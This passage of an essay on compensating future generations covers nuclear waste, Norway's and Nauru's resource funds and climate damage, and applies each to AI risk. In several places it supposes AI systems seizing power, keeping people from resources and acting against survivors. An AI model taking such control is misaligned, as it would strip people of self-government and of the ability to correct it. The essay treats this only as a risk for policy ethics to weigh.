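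Two power companies, Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, own Posiva and are responsible for its finances, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). Finland forbids importing nuclear waste for disposal, so the country that got the electricity keeps the waste. It will mainly leave people after the 2120s a closed repository that should need no attention, and they will get no payment for the small risk that remains.

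Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, gave some of the credit to the stability of Finnish society, which complicates the argument against relying on future institutions. A closed repository may need no guards, but Finland took more than forty years to reach this point and will need about another hundred to finish. The current licence expires at the end of 2070, so later governments will have to renew it.

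### Leaving the risk where it was

Onkalo will lower the risk from Finland's waste, but that doesn't settle how low the risk ought to be. In *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*, a chapter of *Energy and the Future*, Cochran and Bodde (1983) both start from a neutrality criterion, under which a policy should expose later generations to no more risk than they would have faced if nobody had produced the waste. They disagree about which risks and benefits to include.

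Thomas Cochran considers only the waste, and argues that its risk to all future generations should be no greater than, or at least comparable to, the risk from the original uranium ore if nobody had mined it. He imagines turning the waste back into ore by magic and putting it in the same kind of rock, which would leave everyone facing the same danger as before. Real waste is much more toxic than the ore at first, so a repository must perform best in its first 2,000 years or so. Cochran would use several independent barriers, each sufficient if the others failed. He distrusts approval based on a single mathematical model of the whole site, because the model may only reflect its author's beliefs about the world.

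Cochran also refuses to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the danger. Supporters say that later people will gain more from a technologically advanced society than they lose through the waste. Cochran replies that a fair exchange would have to reflect the preferences of everyone affected, and nobody can consult people who are not yet born. He concludes that the least unfair course is to leave the earth as we found it. A policy that met his standard would add no risk, so there would be nothing to compensate anyone for.

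David Bodde thinks this standard is too narrow. If we saw a man smoking on a railway track as a train approached, we would warn him about the train before we mentioned the cigarette. Bodde considers carbon dioxide from coal a more immediate danger than buried waste, and nuclear power one way to avoid it. He would therefore weigh the hazard from waste against other hazards, and also leave later people better technology and institutions. He also points out that there is no obvious point at which to stop making a repository safer, since one can always make a barrier thicker.

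Bodde is right that a country could waste money on a tenth barrier while neglecting a worse danger. But in his example we are only bystanders. If we had sold the man the cigarettes, we would still owe him for the damage to his lungs after saving him from the train. Cochran's standard has a different weakness, since it adds up risks regardless of who bears them. In 2024 American reactors got 33% of their uranium from Canada and 22% from Kazakhstan. If the United States buried the resulting waste in Nevada, the total risk might be no greater than before, but some of it would have moved from Canadians and Kazakhs to Nevadans.

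Behnam Taebi's *The Morally Desirable Option for Nuclear Power Production* (2011) argues that the present generation has a duty both not to harm later people and to sustain their well-being, as far as energy resources allow. His earlier paper with Kloosterman shows how a choice of technology can affect both. Reprocessing spent fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium makes uranium supplies last longer, and reduces the time that the remaining waste takes to become no more toxic than the ore to about 5,000 years. A further process that destroys other long-lived elements might shorten it to between 500 and 1,000 years, though in 2007 it existed only in laboratories. However, separating plutonium makes it easier to steal or use in weapons, so this is an unusual case in which people alive now could reduce the risk to later people by accepting more risk themselves. Taebi and Kloosterman ask supporters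 of reprocessing to justify this extra risk and to show that the future benefit is real.

In *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics* (2004), Kristian Skagen Ekeli limits these duties because we know so little about the future. Nobody can predict what technology people will have in a thousand years, so we can't know which resources they will need. We do know that they will need clean water and food, and Ekeli holds us responsible for not undermining their ability to meet such needs. This favours protecting them from harm over leaving them resources. A store of plutonium might be valuable or useless to them, but radioactive drinking water will be bad for them whatever they invent.

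### When the hosts are offered money

The 1982 American law also provides benefits for the states, tribes and local communities that host a site, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). Payments like these can backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering a site for nuclear waste. Their paper *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said they would accept a repository in their own community, though many thought it dangerous.

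They then asked the same people the same question, but added that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. Depending on the interview, the offer was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year. Support fell from about 155 people to 75, or 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. The interviewers then raised the offer for everyone who had refused. The lowest offer rose to $3,263 and the highest to $8,700, but only one person changed their mind.

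Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think support fell because many people had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, and the money turned that duty into a sale. Some of those who refused said they could not be bribed. If those who refused had been holding out for a better price, more of them should have accepted the second offer. People may instead have taken the money as a sign of greater danger, but the survey gave little support to this. Because the same people answered both questions, the fall cannot be due to a difference between two groups. The offers were hypothetical, though, and people may answer differently when the money is real.

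The people surveyed would themselves have been deciding whether to host the repository. A bribe is a payment for a decision, and people who are not yet born have no part in this one. The survey therefore does not show that later generations would resent a bequest. It is more relevant to the living people who must decide on their behalf. If a generous fund for posterity makes a risk seem already paid for, voters may stop asking whether they ought to impose it at all.

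### What AI policy could borrow

The American fund shows how to collect money for protection against a distant danger. The government charged users a small amount while they benefited, without needing to know who might eventually be harmed. A similar charge on AI services could pay for protective work. But the fund's history shows that somebody must have the authority to spend the money and an acceptable plan for doing so. Congress never created a substitute for Yucca Mountain, so the fund's $51 billion has done little for the people it was supposed to protect.

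Governments could also copy the cap on risk. On the rough calculation above, the Yucca Mountain rules allow the most exposed person an added lifetime risk of death of about 0.35%. Hubinger's figure for AI, more than 10% within a decade, is nearly thirty times higher. But it would be much harder to check whether an AI company complied with such a cap. Physicists know how fast each element in spent fuel decays, and geologists can test samples of the rock around it. Nobody has comparable measurements of how likely a future AI system is to seize power. Cochran's neutrality is even harder to apply, because it uses unmined uranium as a baseline and AI has no equivalent. Developers might say that AI will reduce other dangers by more than it adds, but Cochran would not let them count those reductions.

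Nuclear waste and AI risk differ most in what would remain after a failure. If the repository at Yucca Mountain leaked, it would poison water in one part of Nevada over many years. People elsewhere could bring clean water, treat the sick and perhaps dig up the canisters, and any money left in the fund would still be worth something. The waste would also keep getting less radioactive on its own. By contrast, AI systems that had taken control could keep acting against the survivors, and extinction would leave nobody to help.

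## Norway and Nauru: leaving savings in place of a used-up resource

Radioactive waste leaves later people with something harmful, whereas using up oil or phosphate deprives them of something useful. The resource can't be replaced, but people can save some of the money it earned. Norway and the Pacific island of Nauru both tried to do this, but only Norway still has the money.

### Hartwick's rule

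Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, considered whether a country with a fixed stock of oil could keep up its standard of living for ever. In the model, which Solow published in 1974, yearly output is

*Q* = *K*<sup>α</sup> *R*<sup>β</sup> *L*<sup>1−α−β</sup>,

where *K* is the country's capital (its machines and buildings), *R* is the oil it uses that year and *L* is its labour. The exponents α and β are the shares of output that go to the owners of capital and of oil. The oil's share, β*Q*, is its rent, meaning what it earns beyond the cost of getting it out, which the model takes to be zero. Without any oil the country produces nothing, but more capital can always make up for using less of it.

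The economist John Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, found a simple way to keep consumption per head constant, and a journal published it in 1977. Each year the country invests the whole rent in new capital and consumes the rest. It works like this:

1. Investing β*Q* makes capital grow at the rate β*Q*/*K*, which adds αβ*Q*/*K* to the growth rate of output.
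2. Owners will keep oil for later only if its price rises as fast as the return on capital, α*Q*/*K*. The price is β*Q*/*R*, so with steady output, oil use has to fall at that same rate. This takes αβ*Q*/*K* off the growth rate of output.
3. The gain and the loss cancel out. Output stays at *Q* and consumption at (1 − β)*Q*.

The oil lasts forever only if capital's share exceeds oil's (α > β). Otherwise oil use falls too slowly and any finite stock runs out. The basic model also assumes the population does not grow and capital never wears out.

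Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. A country produces $100 billion a year with $300 billion of capital, and has 1,500 million barrels of oil. In the first year it uses 100 million barrels, worth $100 each, so the rent is $10 billion.

| Year | Capital if rent is invested | Oil used that year (barrels) | Oil left (barrels) | Consumption if rent is invested | Consumption if rent is spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
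| 0 | $300 billion | 100 million | 1,500 million | $90 billion | $100 billion |
| 30 | $600 billion | 12.5 million | 375 million | $90 billion | $81 billion |
| 60 | $900 billion | 3.7 million | 167 million | $90 billion | $72 billion |
| 90 | $1,200 billion | 1.6 million | 94 million | $90 billion | $66 billion |

In the last column, the country uses the same oil each year but never adds to its capital. Spending the rent makes people better off for about twelve years, and after that everyone is poorer.

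Wear and tear could undo this result, as Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) warn. If 2% of the capital wore out every year, replacing it would take the whole $10 billion once capital reached $500 billion, leaving nothing to make up for the shrinking supply of oil. A country that saves its rent in a given year may also still be living beyond its means. If it is pumping oil too fast, the price is too low, and so is the rent it saves.

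### Equal opportunities instead of the same oil

Whether anyone ought to follow Hartwick's rule is a moral question. In *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1997) starts from the principle that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for. A Norwegian born in 2080, for example, is not responsible for being born after the oil has gone. Barry concludes that it is unjust to leave later people fewer opportunities than we have. Applied to oil, this means leaving them as good a chance of keeping warm, travelling and earning a living by other means, since no generation could ever burn any oil if it had to leave the same barrels to the next.

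Barry's standard measures opportunities rather than satisfied preferences because people adapt to damaged surroundings. A child who has never seen a forest may not miss it, but she has still lost something. Nozick's full compensation, by contrast, depends on the victim's own preferences. Barry's standard also avoids much of the non-identity problem because it compares later people's opportunities with ours, not with what they would have had if we had acted differently.

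The same comparison can set too low a standard for the present generation. If technology is going to double incomes anyway, a country could use up all its oil, spend the proceeds and still leave its descendants better off than itself. They would have no complaint under Barry's standard, but an ordinary inheritance would not compensate them for the lost oil.

Economists who discount the future ask even less of us. At 5% a year, a loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as less than $8 million today. The economist Talbot Page argues in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* that preserving opportunities is closer to how we ordinarily think about justice between people alive at the same time than discounting is.

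### Norway's fund

Oil companies made their first big find off Norway in 1969. In 1990, parliament created a fund for the state's surplus oil and gas income, and the government first paid into it in 1996. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, the government should on average spend no more each year than the fund's expected return above inflation. The government estimated that return at 4%, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The capital is supposed to remain for later generations.

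According to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. That is about $2.5 trillion, or some 3.9 million kroner for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Spending 3% of it each year would provide about 660 billion kroner. The fund's value fell by slightly more than that in the third quarter, though only 278 billion of the fall came from investment losses. Between 1998 and 2025, however, the fund returned an average of 4.3% a year after inflation and costs, according to *Key figures* from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs it.

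The future Norwegians who will have to live without the oil will also inherit the fund. The fund does not compensate people in other countries whom carbon dioxide from Norwegian oil may harm; compensating them is a matter for climate funds.

### How Nauru lost its money

Nauru, officially called Naoero since 2026, is a coral island of 21 square kilometres. Much of it consisted of phosphate, which makes excellent fertiliser. Mining began in 1906, and after the First World War Australia ran the island on behalf of Britain, New Zealand and itself. The three countries' phosphate commissioners sold the phosphate to farmers at home below the world price. In 1922 a Nauruan landowner received two pence a ton. Australian administrators had set up a trust fund in 1921 because they thought Nauruans were not used to handling money, and they added others later.

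Pollock's *Nauru Phosphate History and the Resource Curse Narrative* (2014) shows that the beneficiaries knew little about these funds. The League of Nations and later the United Nations supervised Australia's rule, but neither could find out what the funds held. The commissioners told the UN that their finances were confidential. Nauru became independent in 1968 without a clear account of what it owned.

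Nauru's new government knew that the phosphate would run out and planned to invest the income. In *From Riches to Rags* (2004), the economist Helen Hughes estimated how much it could have saved. From 1968 to 2002 Nauru exported 43 million tonnes of phosphate, worth A$3.6 billion in 2000 prices. Hughes allowed 30% for production costs and 20% for consumption, which left A$1.8 billion to invest. Hartwick's rule is stricter and would have required Nauru to save the whole rent of A$2.5 billion. If Nauru had invested half of each year's export income at the 4.3% a year that Norway's fund has earned, it would have had about A$4.6 billion by the end of 2001. Nauruans could have spent 3% of that each year, or about A$12,500 for every inhabitant, without reducing the capital.

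Instead, Hughes thought the country's net assets were worth A$30 million at best. She describes several ways in which Nauru lost the money:

- The national airline lost between A$40 million and A$80 million a year. At the higher figure, it alone would have used up A$1.8 billion in 23 years.
- The government bought property in Melbourne at inflated prices.
- On advice that came through an Australian law firm, it put A$60 million into dubious bank instruments. One of the firm's partners disappeared with A$6 million.
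- It spent A$3 million on a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, and more than 100 dignitaries flew in for the first night, according to RNZ (2025). The show closed within a month.
- When phosphate income fell, the government borrowed against its investments to keep up its spending. In 2004 a lender began to seize the properties after Nauru failed to repay a loan of A$236 million.

Pollock reports that mining advisers had forecast that mining would end in 1996, and that some 6,000 people expected a payout from the royalty trust when it did and had already planned how to spend it. In 1993 they protested because no government could tell them how much they would get or when. Later governments never explained where the money had gone.

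### Why one fund lasted

Hughes blames Nauru's losses on the neglect of private property. Colonial officials and then Nauru's own governments kept the money in common funds that politicians could plunder, so she wanted to divide what was left among Nauruan families. That might have limited the theft, but it would have provided poorly for future generations, because parents could have spent all of it. Norway's fund is also common property, so common ownership alone cannot explain Nauru's losses.

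Pollock puts more of the blame on the colonial authorities, who underpaid Nauruans and hid the accounts. Their conduct explains why Nauru started with too little and why its people had no practice in checking their trustees, but not what happened to the income after 1968, which Nauruan governments controlled.

The funds also differed in who made decisions and who could see the results. In Norway, the finance ministry sets the mandate, the central bank chooses the investments within it, and parliament represents the people who own the fund. The manager publishes results every quarter, so Norwegians learned of the latest loss within about three weeks. In Nauru, according to Hughes, politicians and officials travelled the world making investments on the spur of the moment, while the public accounts were years late. Nauru also had no effective limit on spending, and once its income fell, nothing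 stopped the government from borrowing against the savings.

A future parliament could abandon Norway's spending guideline, and people who are not yet born could not object. The guideline has lasted because voters and politicians have chosen to keep to it. The economist Kenneth Arrow and his co-authors count institutions as part of a society's "productive base", along with its capital and knowledge, because they guide how people use everything else. On that view, Norwegians will inherit both the fund and the habits and laws that have protected it, and Nauru's phosphate money was worth much less because it came without such habits and laws.

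Nauru set up a new trust fund in 2015. It passed A$500 million (US$357 million) in 2026, beating its target for 2035, according to PINA's *Naoero’s intergenerational fund crosses $500m milestone* (2026). Nauru's president chairs the fund's committee, which also includes officials from Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan, and the government does not plan to draw on the money until 2033. Foreign members make it harder for one government to raid the fund, but foreigners also ran the colonial funds, so the published reports and minutes may protect the money better. Donor governments have also paid into the new fund, so only part of it is compensation from the people who used up the phosphate to their successors.

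### A loss that comes in small pieces

Resource depletion is the easiest burden on future generations to compensate for. It causes a measurable and certain loss, so Norway did not have to guess whether compensation would be needed. The loss is also divisible, so a country that sells a tenth of its oil can save the proceeds from that tenth. Most importantly, the people who go without the oil will be alive to receive the savings.

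A risk of extinction cannot be divided in this way. A society that runs a 1% risk loses either its whole future or none of it, rather than a 1% share that it could replace. If it loses everything, even a fund endowed from AI profits and run as carefully as Norway's would be useless.

### Can savings replace everything?

Economists disagree about which losses savings can make up for. Supporters of weak sustainability think a generation has done its duty if the total value of what it leaves, natural and man-made, does not fall. Supporters of strong sustainability think some natural things have no adequate substitute, so each generation must pass those things on.

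Hartwick's example makes the weak view look safer than it is. In year 0, the country produced $1,000 of goods for every barrel of oil. By year 90 it produced $64,000 per barrel, and that figure must keep rising forever. If machines could never get more than $10,000 of output from a barrel, the whole stock could support only $15 trillion of output, enough for 150 years at the original rate of output. Defenders of the weak view can reply that people will switch to solar or nuclear power and won't need oil. That is a good answer for oil, but it depends on oil being valuable mainly for its energy.

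Gowdy and McDaniel (1999), in *The physical destruction of Nauru*, call the island an example of weak sustainability. Mining stripped about four-fifths of it and left a field of coral pinnacles. Nauru is not quite a fair test of weak sustainability, which requires people to keep the savings, because it lost both its land and its money. A better question is whether savings of A$4.6 billion would have made up for the land.

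Hughes thinks there was little to make up for, because nobody could farm the interior before the mining. Pollock describes the same ground as forest that gave Nauruans building materials, birds to eat and paths between their districts. Money can buy timber and food from elsewhere, but it cannot replace the two hills in the interior where, by tradition, Nauruans' ancestors first landed.

### Survival and control over the future

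Survival is even harder to replace than oil. Someone without oil can use a solar panel, but in Broome's tunnel example, a worker who accepts $1,000 for a small risk of death would not accept any amount of money for certain death.

Human control over the future is a harder case, because people often give up control for other benefits. Hughes suggested that Nauruans might hand their island to Australia in return for full citizenship, and noted that the most prosperous Pacific territories have ties to a richer country. If a nation can reasonably trade away its sovereignty, perhaps humanity could reasonably accept a comfortable life under AI systems that made the important decisions.

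Nauru's history suggests that people may put a very high value on governing themselves. Before Nauru became independent, Australia offered its people a new home on Curtis Island, off Queensland, to replace the land they were losing. A Nauruan delegation met with racist remarks in Brisbane, and under their leader, Hammer de Roburt, Nauruans turned the offer down and chose independence. They were entitled to accept or refuse, a choice that later generations living under AI control would not have.

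Control also protects everything else in a bequest. Nauruans who became Australian citizens could have voted, gone to court or moved away if Australia treated them badly. People who had permanently lost control to AI systems could do these things, or keep their savings, only if the systems let them. Barry's standard supports the same conclusion, because well-fed people who cannot change how they live have fewer opportunities than we do, however large their income. Savings therefore cannot make up for a permanent loss of control. Handing over particular decisions, such as how to run a power grid, is different as long as later people can take them back.

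## Climate damage: compensating future people with capital and knowledge

Norway's oil fund will compensate Norwegians for oil they can no longer sell, but not the people harmed by burning that oil. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so most of those people are not yet born. Like AI developers, emitters endanger people who cannot endanger them in return, and some of the victims will die. But most people will probably survive climate change, so they can receive whatever earlier generations leave them.

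### The argument from richer descendants

Some people think the present generation has already compensated its descendants for climate damage, because they will be much richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the descendants of someone who lives on $20,000 a year today will have about $145,000 a year in a century. If climate change takes a tenth of that, they will still have about $130,000. Burning coal and oil helped pay for the machines, hospitals and science behind this growth, so on balance later people seem to gain.

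Hedberg (2013), in the philosophy master's thesis *Wouldn't Future People Like to Know?*, calls this the Compensatory Benefits Objection. It holds that the harm is morally permissible because the benefits at least match it. Hedberg doubts that they do, because hundreds of millions of people may face floods, hunger or water shortages this century. That would be terrible, but it does not show that the losses exceed the gains to everyone else.

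A better reason for doubt is that the growth may not last. Rezai, Foley and Taylor (2010), in *Global Warming and Economic Externalities*, simulated a world economy that spends nothing on cutting emissions. Capital builds up for about a century, until climate damage makes it so unproductive that consumption per person falls, ending up almost 20% below its level when the paper was written. The model is pessimistic, since it assumes that a dollar of output always releases the same amount of carbon, and that roughly doubling the carbon dioxide in the air at that time would destroy all production. Still, we can't assume that later people will be wealthy, because climate damage may itself reduce their wealth.

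The argument also weighs climate damage alongside everything else later people inherit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* calls this kind of approach Integrationist, and calls judging climate change separately Isolationist. An Integrationist still has to ask who gets the benefits.

### Gains for some, harm to others

Suppose growth makes each of a hundred people living a century from now $110,000 richer, and a heatwave then kills one of them. The gains total $11 million, more than the $10 million value of a statistical life implied by the tunnel workers' wages, so an economist adding up gains and losses would approve. The man who died shared in the growth while he lived, but nobody would call that full compensation for his death.

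Broome made this objection in *Climate Matters* (2012, pp. 60–61), arguing that justice is a duty to individuals and requires compensation for each of them. In his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), he explains why by separating duties of justice, which people owe to particular others, from the duty of goodness, which is to make the world better. For example, a surgeon who killed a visitor and gave the visitor's organs to five dying patients would save more lives than she took, but would still wrong the visitor.

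Broome thinks that emitters wrong people too. He cites a rough calculation that an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her lifetime, shortening other people's lives by some months in total. She does this knowingly and mostly for her own benefit.

The philosopher John Nolt, who supervised Hedberg's thesis, makes a different objection, which, unlike Broome's, would remain even if every victim received enough compensation. As in Shiffrin's story of the gold cubes, somebody who breaks a stranger's arm and gives her $1 million may leave her better off, but he only guessed that she would think so. As Hedberg points out, she might be a painter who will never paint as well again.

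In a 2010 essay, the political theorist Simon Caney argued that climate change threatens human rights to life, health and subsistence. Such rights protect a minimum for each person, so nobody can justify violating them by making other people richer. Hedberg relies on the same three rights. On this version of the objection, a bequest still matters if it keeps particular people above the minimum. A farmer whose crops fail can eat if she is rich enough to buy imported food, and a town rich enough to build a sea wall may prevent drownings. But giving money to a family after someone has drowned does not protect that person's right to life.

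Broome's demand for individual compensation fits awkwardly with his acceptance of the non-identity problem. If the whole present generation cut its emissions, different people would be born. He concludes that someone living 150 years from now cannot accuse the present generation of injustice, though it has failed in its duty of goodness. A single emitter changes few births, so this excuse is much weaker for an individual. It would be strange if millions of people each did an injustice but did none collectively. Hedberg avoids this problem by holding that whoever is alive then will have human rights, which people can violate now without knowing who will hold them. The philosopher Robert Elliot compared this to leaving a booby-trapped time capsule for somebody to open.

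Broome cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that $7.40, invested at 5.5% a year, would cover the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. After a century, $7.40 would grow to about $1,565 at that rate, but only to about $500 at the 4.3% that Norway's fund has earned. An emitter who wanted to compensate her victims would not know how much harm she had done, and she could not find everyone around the world who suffers a small part of it. Broome therefore advises her to offset her emissions by paying for an equal reduction elsewhere. Offsetting is mitigation, because if it works she adds nothing to the warming and has no one to compensate.

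### Cutting emissions at the future's expense

In *The Economic Fundamentals of Global Warming*, the economist Duncan Foley (2007) proposes that future people in effect pay the present to protect the climate. Emissions are an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Because emitters ignore this cost, the world invests too little in protecting the climate and too much in ordinary capital such as factories. Foley would move some of the investment from factories to cutting emissions and leave consumption today unchanged. Under Hartwick's rule, a generation must add capital to make up for the oil it uses, whereas Foley would let it leave less capital because it leaves a better climate.

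Suppose the present generation has $100 to divide between consumption, ordinary investment and cutting emissions. Each dollar of ordinary investment gives the next generation $4 to consume. If nobody cuts emissions, climate damage costs that generation $20. Spending $2 now to cut emissions would reduce the damage to $5.

| Policy | Consumed now | Ordinary investment | Spent on cutting emissions | Climate damage later | Consumed later |
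|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | $75 | $25 | $0 | $20 | $80 |
| Present people pay | $73 | $25 | $2 | $5 | $95 |
| Later people pay | $75 | $23 | $2 | $5 | $87 |
| Later people pay, plus a reward | $76 | $22 | $2 | $5 | $83 |

If later people pay and add a reward, both generations consume more than they would under business as usual. Later people would consume even more if the present generation paid. In effect, they give up $8 of the $95 they could have had so that present people can avoid a $2 sacrifice.

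Foley suggests that in practice governments would tax carbon, compensate people through cuts in other taxes or better public services, and borrow to cover the shortfall. Borrowing raises interest rates, which discourages the least profitable ordinary investments, and later taxpayers repay the debt. A generation in between might inherit less capital before the climate benefits arrive, but it could maintain its consumption by also investing less, passing the cost on to the people who will benefit.

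Broome adopted the proposal because he had become cynical about climate negotiations. He thinks the best policy would involve some sacrifice now, but governments refuse to ask their voters for one. He does not think the proposal is fair. If someone hurts you every day, you may be better off paying her to stop, but she has still treated you unjustly. Broome hopes governments will eventually cancel the debt, which would move resources back to later people.

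In a simulation by Rezai and colleagues, spending 1–2% of world output on cutting emissions allows consumption to keep rising until it is more than four times as high as it would be without the cuts. Under their main assumptions, people in the first decade consume slightly less than under business as usual, but this loss disappears if the model puts more weight on keeping consumption even across generations.

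In *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, the philosopher Rob Lawlor (2016) argues that economic theory cannot show that climate change can be solved without sacrifice. He points out that people usually want more for giving something up than they would have paid to get it. Someone who has just bought a house for £350,000 would probably want more than that if the government decided to knock it down. Compensation also requires something worth buying, and a tax cut is a poor substitute for foreign holidays if most of the other things people would like to buy also cause emissions. Finally, an economy that gives up fossil fuels may have less energy for a time, and so less output to share. The simulation cannot show whether there are enough low-carbon goods, because its economy produces only one good. Lawlor is right that answering this requires evidence about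 the goods and energy actually available.

Governments could use the same method to slow down AI. If a delay cost people some income, governments could borrow money to compensate them, and people in a safer future would repay the debt. This avoids the usual problem with compensating for extinction, because the recipients are alive now and the debt has to be repaid only if humanity survives. But the payment would not compensate someone who died of a disease that faster AI development would have cured. Paying AI companies to stop would also be hard to defend if Nozick was right that you need not pay a man to stop playing Russian roulette on you.

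### McKinnon's fund

Foley's scheme would reduce climate damage, but some people would still suffer. In *Climate Change and Future Justice*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes that the present generation create a fund for them. Members of later generations could apply to it if the risks imposed on them turned into harm.

People usually become liable for compensation only once they have harmed somebody. McKinnon, in *Climate Justice in a Carbon Budget*, argues that imposing an impermissible risk should be enough to make them liable for paying into a compensation fund. The people who create the risk would contribute while they are alive, before the outcome, and only the people it harms would collect afterwards. Nobody would have to guess in advance who the victims will be, and the money wouldn't be spread thinly over everyone who was exposed.

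The fund would still have to survive until the victims needed it. Hedberg adds that money is of little use in a famine if there is no food to buy, so victims may need food or medical help instead. He also describes a "double-burden problem", in which any scheme that takes several generations relies on later people to keep it going, although they are suffering the damage themselves and may have done little to cause it.

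McKinnon worries that rich emitters would treat their contributions as permits to pollute, so she would prohibit some emissions however much the emitter was willing to pay. She also proposes an international crime of "postericide" for intentional or reckless conduct that threatens human extinction. She has fossil fuel companies and obstructive governments in mind, but her definition does not mention carbon, so it could apply to an AI developer who knowingly took such a risk. A trial would have to take place before the catastrophe. Her fund could help people injured in a smaller AI disaster if the institution and its money survived.

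### Hedberg's three tests

Hedberg asks what, besides money, would be suitable compensation for people whose needs nobody can predict. He thinks it must pass three tests:

1. It must be valuable to the people who receive it.
2. It must be something that people can reasonably expect to preserve across generations.
3. It must not be something they are already owed on other grounds.

He explains the last of these with a story about two friends. Fred borrows $100 from Betty and then scrapes her car, which will cost $100 to repair. He now owes her $200, because repaying the loan would not compensate her for the damage. Similarly, a generation that already owes its successors a fair share of natural resources cannot count those same resources as compensation for damaging the climate.

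Hedberg uses the friends again to show why the recipient's preferences matter. Fred offers Betty a $100 gift card for an online shop, and argues that it will go further there than cash would elsewhere. He may be right, but if she wants cash he should give her cash. Nobody can ask later people what they want, so Hedberg looks for things that will be useful to them whatever their tastes. He applies his tests to seven kinds of capital:

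| Bequest | Hedberg's assessment |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and wildlife | Unsuitable: already owed, and hard to preserve |
| Goods and infrastructure | Mostly unsuitable: partly owed already, and some of it needs replacing |
| Money | Suitable, at least in the near future |
| Art, historical records and institutions | Partly suitable, though some institutions need reform |
| Means of keeping in contact with others | Doubtful: the technology may not last |
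| Health and abilities | Very valuable, but nobody can hand them over directly |
| Knowledge | Suitable |

Knowledge passes the test of value because people need it to solve practical problems, and the test of durability because people have passed it on for thousands of years. But passing it on may not count as compensation if the present generation already owes it to future people. One argument that it does compares knowledge to an inherited castle. People who enjoy the castle and let it fall down are taking advantage of those who built it. Hedberg replies that this argument requires them at most to maintain the castle, not to add towers. On his view, preserving existing knowledge may already be a duty, but new knowledge can count as compensation.

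Hedberg recognises that people will go on making discoveries whatever they think they owe. He answers that current efforts are unlikely to be enough, and that a formal policy of compensation would show that the present generation takes responsibility for the harm. This doesn't fully answer the objection. The tests also need to require that the recipients would not have had the bequest otherwise. A government could meet this condition by paying for research that nobody else would fund.

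Hedberg would spend most of the money on knowledge that helps directly with climate damage, such as knowledge about clean energy and crops that can withstand more heat. He also suggests research into cooling the planet artificially, so that people facing 5°C of warming in 2100 could decide whether to use it. He proposes keeping the knowledge in several underground stores, with physical copies in case people can no longer read the digital ones.

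Sharing knowledge does not use it up, so Hedberg thinks it is a good way to benefit future people in general when nobody can trace each victim. For the same reason, it is a poor way to compensate the victims. A new medicine may help a family who lost their home in a flood, but it helps neighbours whose homes did not flood just as much. Hedberg would therefore spend most of the compensation on more direct help. He concludes that knowledge is suitable compensation but that no amount of compensation can nullify the harm, noting that people who have died cannot be compensated.

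### Knowledge for people exposed to AI

Knowledge has some advantages over money as compensation for people whom AI might kill. Medical knowledge can help even a small child, unlike money held in trust. Sharing that knowledge with everyone also costs little, so nobody has to predict who will die.

AI developers might claim that their technology will provide this knowledge, but slower and safer development might produce the same discoveries later. Suppose that rushing would bring a cure in 2035 and caution would bring it in 2045. People who are ill in between would gain a great deal from rushing, but someone born in 2050 would have the cure either way. Most of the benefit of rushing would then go to people already alive, while later people would bear part of the risk. Later people might also prefer safety to knowledge, as Betty preferred cash to a gift card.

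After a catastrophe, knowledge would be most useful to survivors who were free to act on it. If AI had caused a pandemic or destroyed power grids, printed instructions for making medicines and growing food could save many lives. Hedberg's underground stores might survive a war, but AI systems that had taken control could destroy them or keep people away. Knowledge of how to keep AI under control would help later people more than any archive, but it would have to come before the catastrophe because it would protect them by lowering the risk.

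## AI wealth: growth, windfall transfers and damages as payment for the risk

Defenders of rapid AI development argue that, besides leaving later people useful knowledge, the technology will make everyone who survives it far richer and longer-lived, and that these gains compensate for the risk. The argument looks especially strong for longer lives. If benefits are counted in years of life, as Broome suggests, ten extra years for someone with forty left would justify a risk of immediate death of up to 20%.

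### Jones's rule

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turned the argument into a model, which a journal published in 2024. He imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf. With probability *p*, AI kills everybody as soon as people adopt it. Otherwise it makes incomes grow much faster. The planner goes ahead if

(1 − *p*) × (value of life with AI) > (value of life without AI).

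Jones derives the value of life from the prices people put on small risks. If a 40-year-old American has a statistical value of $10 million and forty years left, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In the model, a year of life today therefore scores 6 and death scores 0, and the value of more money depends on how far above 6 it could raise the score.

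That depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure by a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the score can never pass 7. At 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Suppose AI made people ten times richer overnight and risk aversion were 2. The score would rise from 6 to 6.9, and the planner would accept any risk below 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%. The same calculation gives these limits for other cases:

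| Survivors' consumption | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times today's | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 times today's | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14.3% | 7.7% |

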